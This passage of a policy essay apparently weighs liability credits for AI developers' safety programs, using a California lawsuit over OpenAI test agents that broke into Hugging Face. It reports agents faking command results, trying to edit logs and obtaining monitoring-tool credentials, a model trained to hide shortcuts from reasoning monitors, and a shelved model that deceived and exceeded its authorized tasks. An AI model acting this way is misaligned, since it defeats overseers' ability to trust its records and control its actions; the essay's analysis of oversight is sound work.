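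California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law. The state wants court orders, OpenAI's profits from the practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be much larger if the judge counted every misleading statement to a customer. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders and the claim on profits are probably a greater threat than the penalties.

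An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had notified the affected organizations and created a framework for disclosing more cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some support. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing, and according to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But under the rule from the *T.J. Hooper* case, a court can find a whole industry careless.

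### How each credit would have treated OpenAI

Most of the proposed credits would have made little difference to OpenAI's liability for this attack.

| Rule | Likely effect for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A jury could weigh the program against the missed warnings, but Hugging Face might recover little if its losses were purely financial |
| Lower penalties, on the federal model | A reduction if the program was effective before the attack, and a separate one for reporting and cooperating |
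| Illinois SB 3444 | None, because the harm was too small |
| Ball's certificate | None, because OpenAI was using its own models |
| Ohio HB 628 | None, unless a verifier had checked this unreleased model for this risk |
| ARCH Act | No strict liability, unless the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure |

The protections based on publication and verification mainly apply to products that other people use. This attack came from a model that OpenAI was still testing, so a certificate for its public models would have been poor evidence about the danger.

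A credit against penalties would raise harder questions. OpenAI announced its role one day after its staff made the connection, by its own account, which deserves some credit. The warnings it missed count against the program, and refusing to give investigators details of other incidents, if California proves it, would count against its cooperation. Arlen and Kraakman suggest separate credits for monitoring and reporting, which would work well here because a judge could reward the announcement without also rewarding the failed monitoring.

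SB 3444 would have mattered more if the same attack had caused $2 billion in property damage. OpenAI could have pointed to its published framework, and the case might have depended on whether it had been reckless. The victims would probably have focused on the decision to continue testing after the June alert. But different people saw different warnings, and a company whose teams didn't share warnings could look less reckless than one whose managers had received every report.

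### Whether developers follow their frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but it can be hard to tell what a framework requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model with this rating, to guard against it deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them.

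OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It admitted that the framework was ambiguous but said it had clarified this point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests suggested that the model couldn't work independently for that long, but it said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on indirect tests.

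The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks independently. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

Violations are very hard to prove when a developer writes an ambiguous rule, interprets it on the day of release and checks compliance with its own tests. If following a safety framework reduced a developer's liability, legislators could tell courts to interpret ambiguous promises against the developer that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

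Developers can also change their promises. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

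SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Some changes are reasonable, since the first frameworks dealt with dangers that nobody yet knew how to measure. But if developers get credit for following their own frameworks, those with weak frameworks can earn it most easily.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies hadn't set numerical limits on acceptable risk or said clearly when they would pause development. The study graded documents, so it doesn't show how well companies followed them.

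Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct in their August 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept a set of safety promises. The average score was just over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights.

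Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A judge who gave credit according to the study's ranking would have given OpenAI the most. The break-in doesn't discredit the study, which measured what companies had disclosed and covered much more than the security of their testing environments.

### When safety concerns delay a model

A decision that requires a company to give something up is better evidence that its program works. Prosecutors already ask whether compliance staff have ever stopped a deal. In a comparable AI case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after the model did badly in *alignment* tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

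According to Reuters' September article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI safety chief Saachi Jain said a new model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect a launch. But the decision came two months after the Hugging Face attack, when 15 states had already told OpenAI to preserve its documents and Alabama had sent a subpoena. Short and Toffel's research on industrial plants is a reason to be cautious about promises made under threat. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Before giving OpenAI credit, a court would want to know whether the company had fixed the problem or relaxed the standard.

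Anthropic's delay looks more voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

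The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay is also weaker evidence of a binding program than the Astra decision, in which a bad test result appears to have changed the company's plans. Amodei chose the delay and could choose differently if a competitor pulled ahead.

### Why clean records can mislead

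A court would have to judge decisions like these largely from records. This is harder with AI because the supervised system writes some of those records. Many advanced models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating.

Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which the company accidentally included the written reasoning when it penalized a model for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

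Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If training penalizes shortcuts that appear in the model's written reasoning, the model scores higher when it takes a shortcut without writing about it. Over time, it can learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive.

An auditor who counted only the shortcuts that the model openly discussed would have reported a large improvement. Reducing developers' liability because their monitoring logs are clean would therefore be dangerous, since they would have less reason to ask why the logs had become cleaner. Google gave this example to explain why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. A court should count an admission like that in the developer's favor.

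OpenAI's agents interfered with their records more directly. They deliberately faked the results of commands in more than 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined. Greenblatt reports that all the fakes the investigators saw were easy to notice, and that the investigators didn't see agents succeed in altering the original copies of their transcripts. The agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. But they had tried to edit some of the logs and had obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

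In Gujarat, a second engineer could check the first reading with separate equipment. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping logs on a system its agents can't reach and comparing them with what changed on its servers. An assessor could test this check by secretly planting a violation and seeing whether anyone catches it.

### What outside assessors can see

METR and Redwood had unusually good access to OpenAI's records but a narrow assignment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment, and they said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

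But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. A judge deciding on a liability credit would need to know about all of these. The investigators also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI now cites their report in its defense. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but the investigators didn't assess how careful the company had been.

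METR has broader access at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees, and compared the six to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

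In November, METR used this access to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. The mistake matters because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and repair its safeguards.

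Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based mainly on what it expected from future models. The August report is therefore evidence that a developer's own risk assessment can be wrong, and METR's review is evidence that well-placed outsiders can find the error within months.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot check METR's judgment and have to trust it. A court could solve part of this problem by examining the evidence in private.

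OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company on an agreed set of questions. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mills notes that the announcement came on the day California sued.

All these assessors depend on developers to invite them. METR refuses payment for such work, which removes one of the pressures that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but a developer can still narrow the next assignment or not offer one. Illinois will make audits compulsory from 2028, though its auditors won't have to judge whether a framework is any good. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Hugging Face's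 chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go further and legally require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

### Missing standards and failure rates

Even an assessor with full access to a developer's safety program would have no settled standard to judge it by. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security experts say OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. A building inspector can check a beam against a published code, but nobody has written an equivalent code for how isolated a testing environment must be or how quickly staff must respond when an agent escapes.

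Outsiders also lack reliable figures on how often safeguards fail. They can conclude little from OpenAI's 80 incidents without knowing how many tests it ran, how it defined a loss of control and how hard it looked. A competitor that reported none might have safer models or worse monitoring. As with internal hotlines, a judge who counted reports against a company would discourage it from finding more incidents.

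The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine several safeguards so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if an agent that defeats the first safeguard can also switch off the other two, one in ten gets through. An assessor judging the program would need to know how often each safeguard fails and whether they tend to fail together.

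Testing can't easily establish how often rare failures occur. If a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, it can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agent that performed a million tasks could still fail up to 1,000 times. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI's agents spent days reasoning about how their test worked, so the second assumption is doubtful.

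A judge could still use emails and logs today to determine whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, who saw an alert, whether that person could stop the work, and how long a repair took. Courts routinely consider such facts in negligence cases, and could use them to reject some programs that exist only on paper. But these facts wouldn't show how much a program had reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

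Some credits would also encourage real programs only if programs that exist only on paper seldom earned them. Nobody has measured how often AI assessors would mistake a paper program for a real one.
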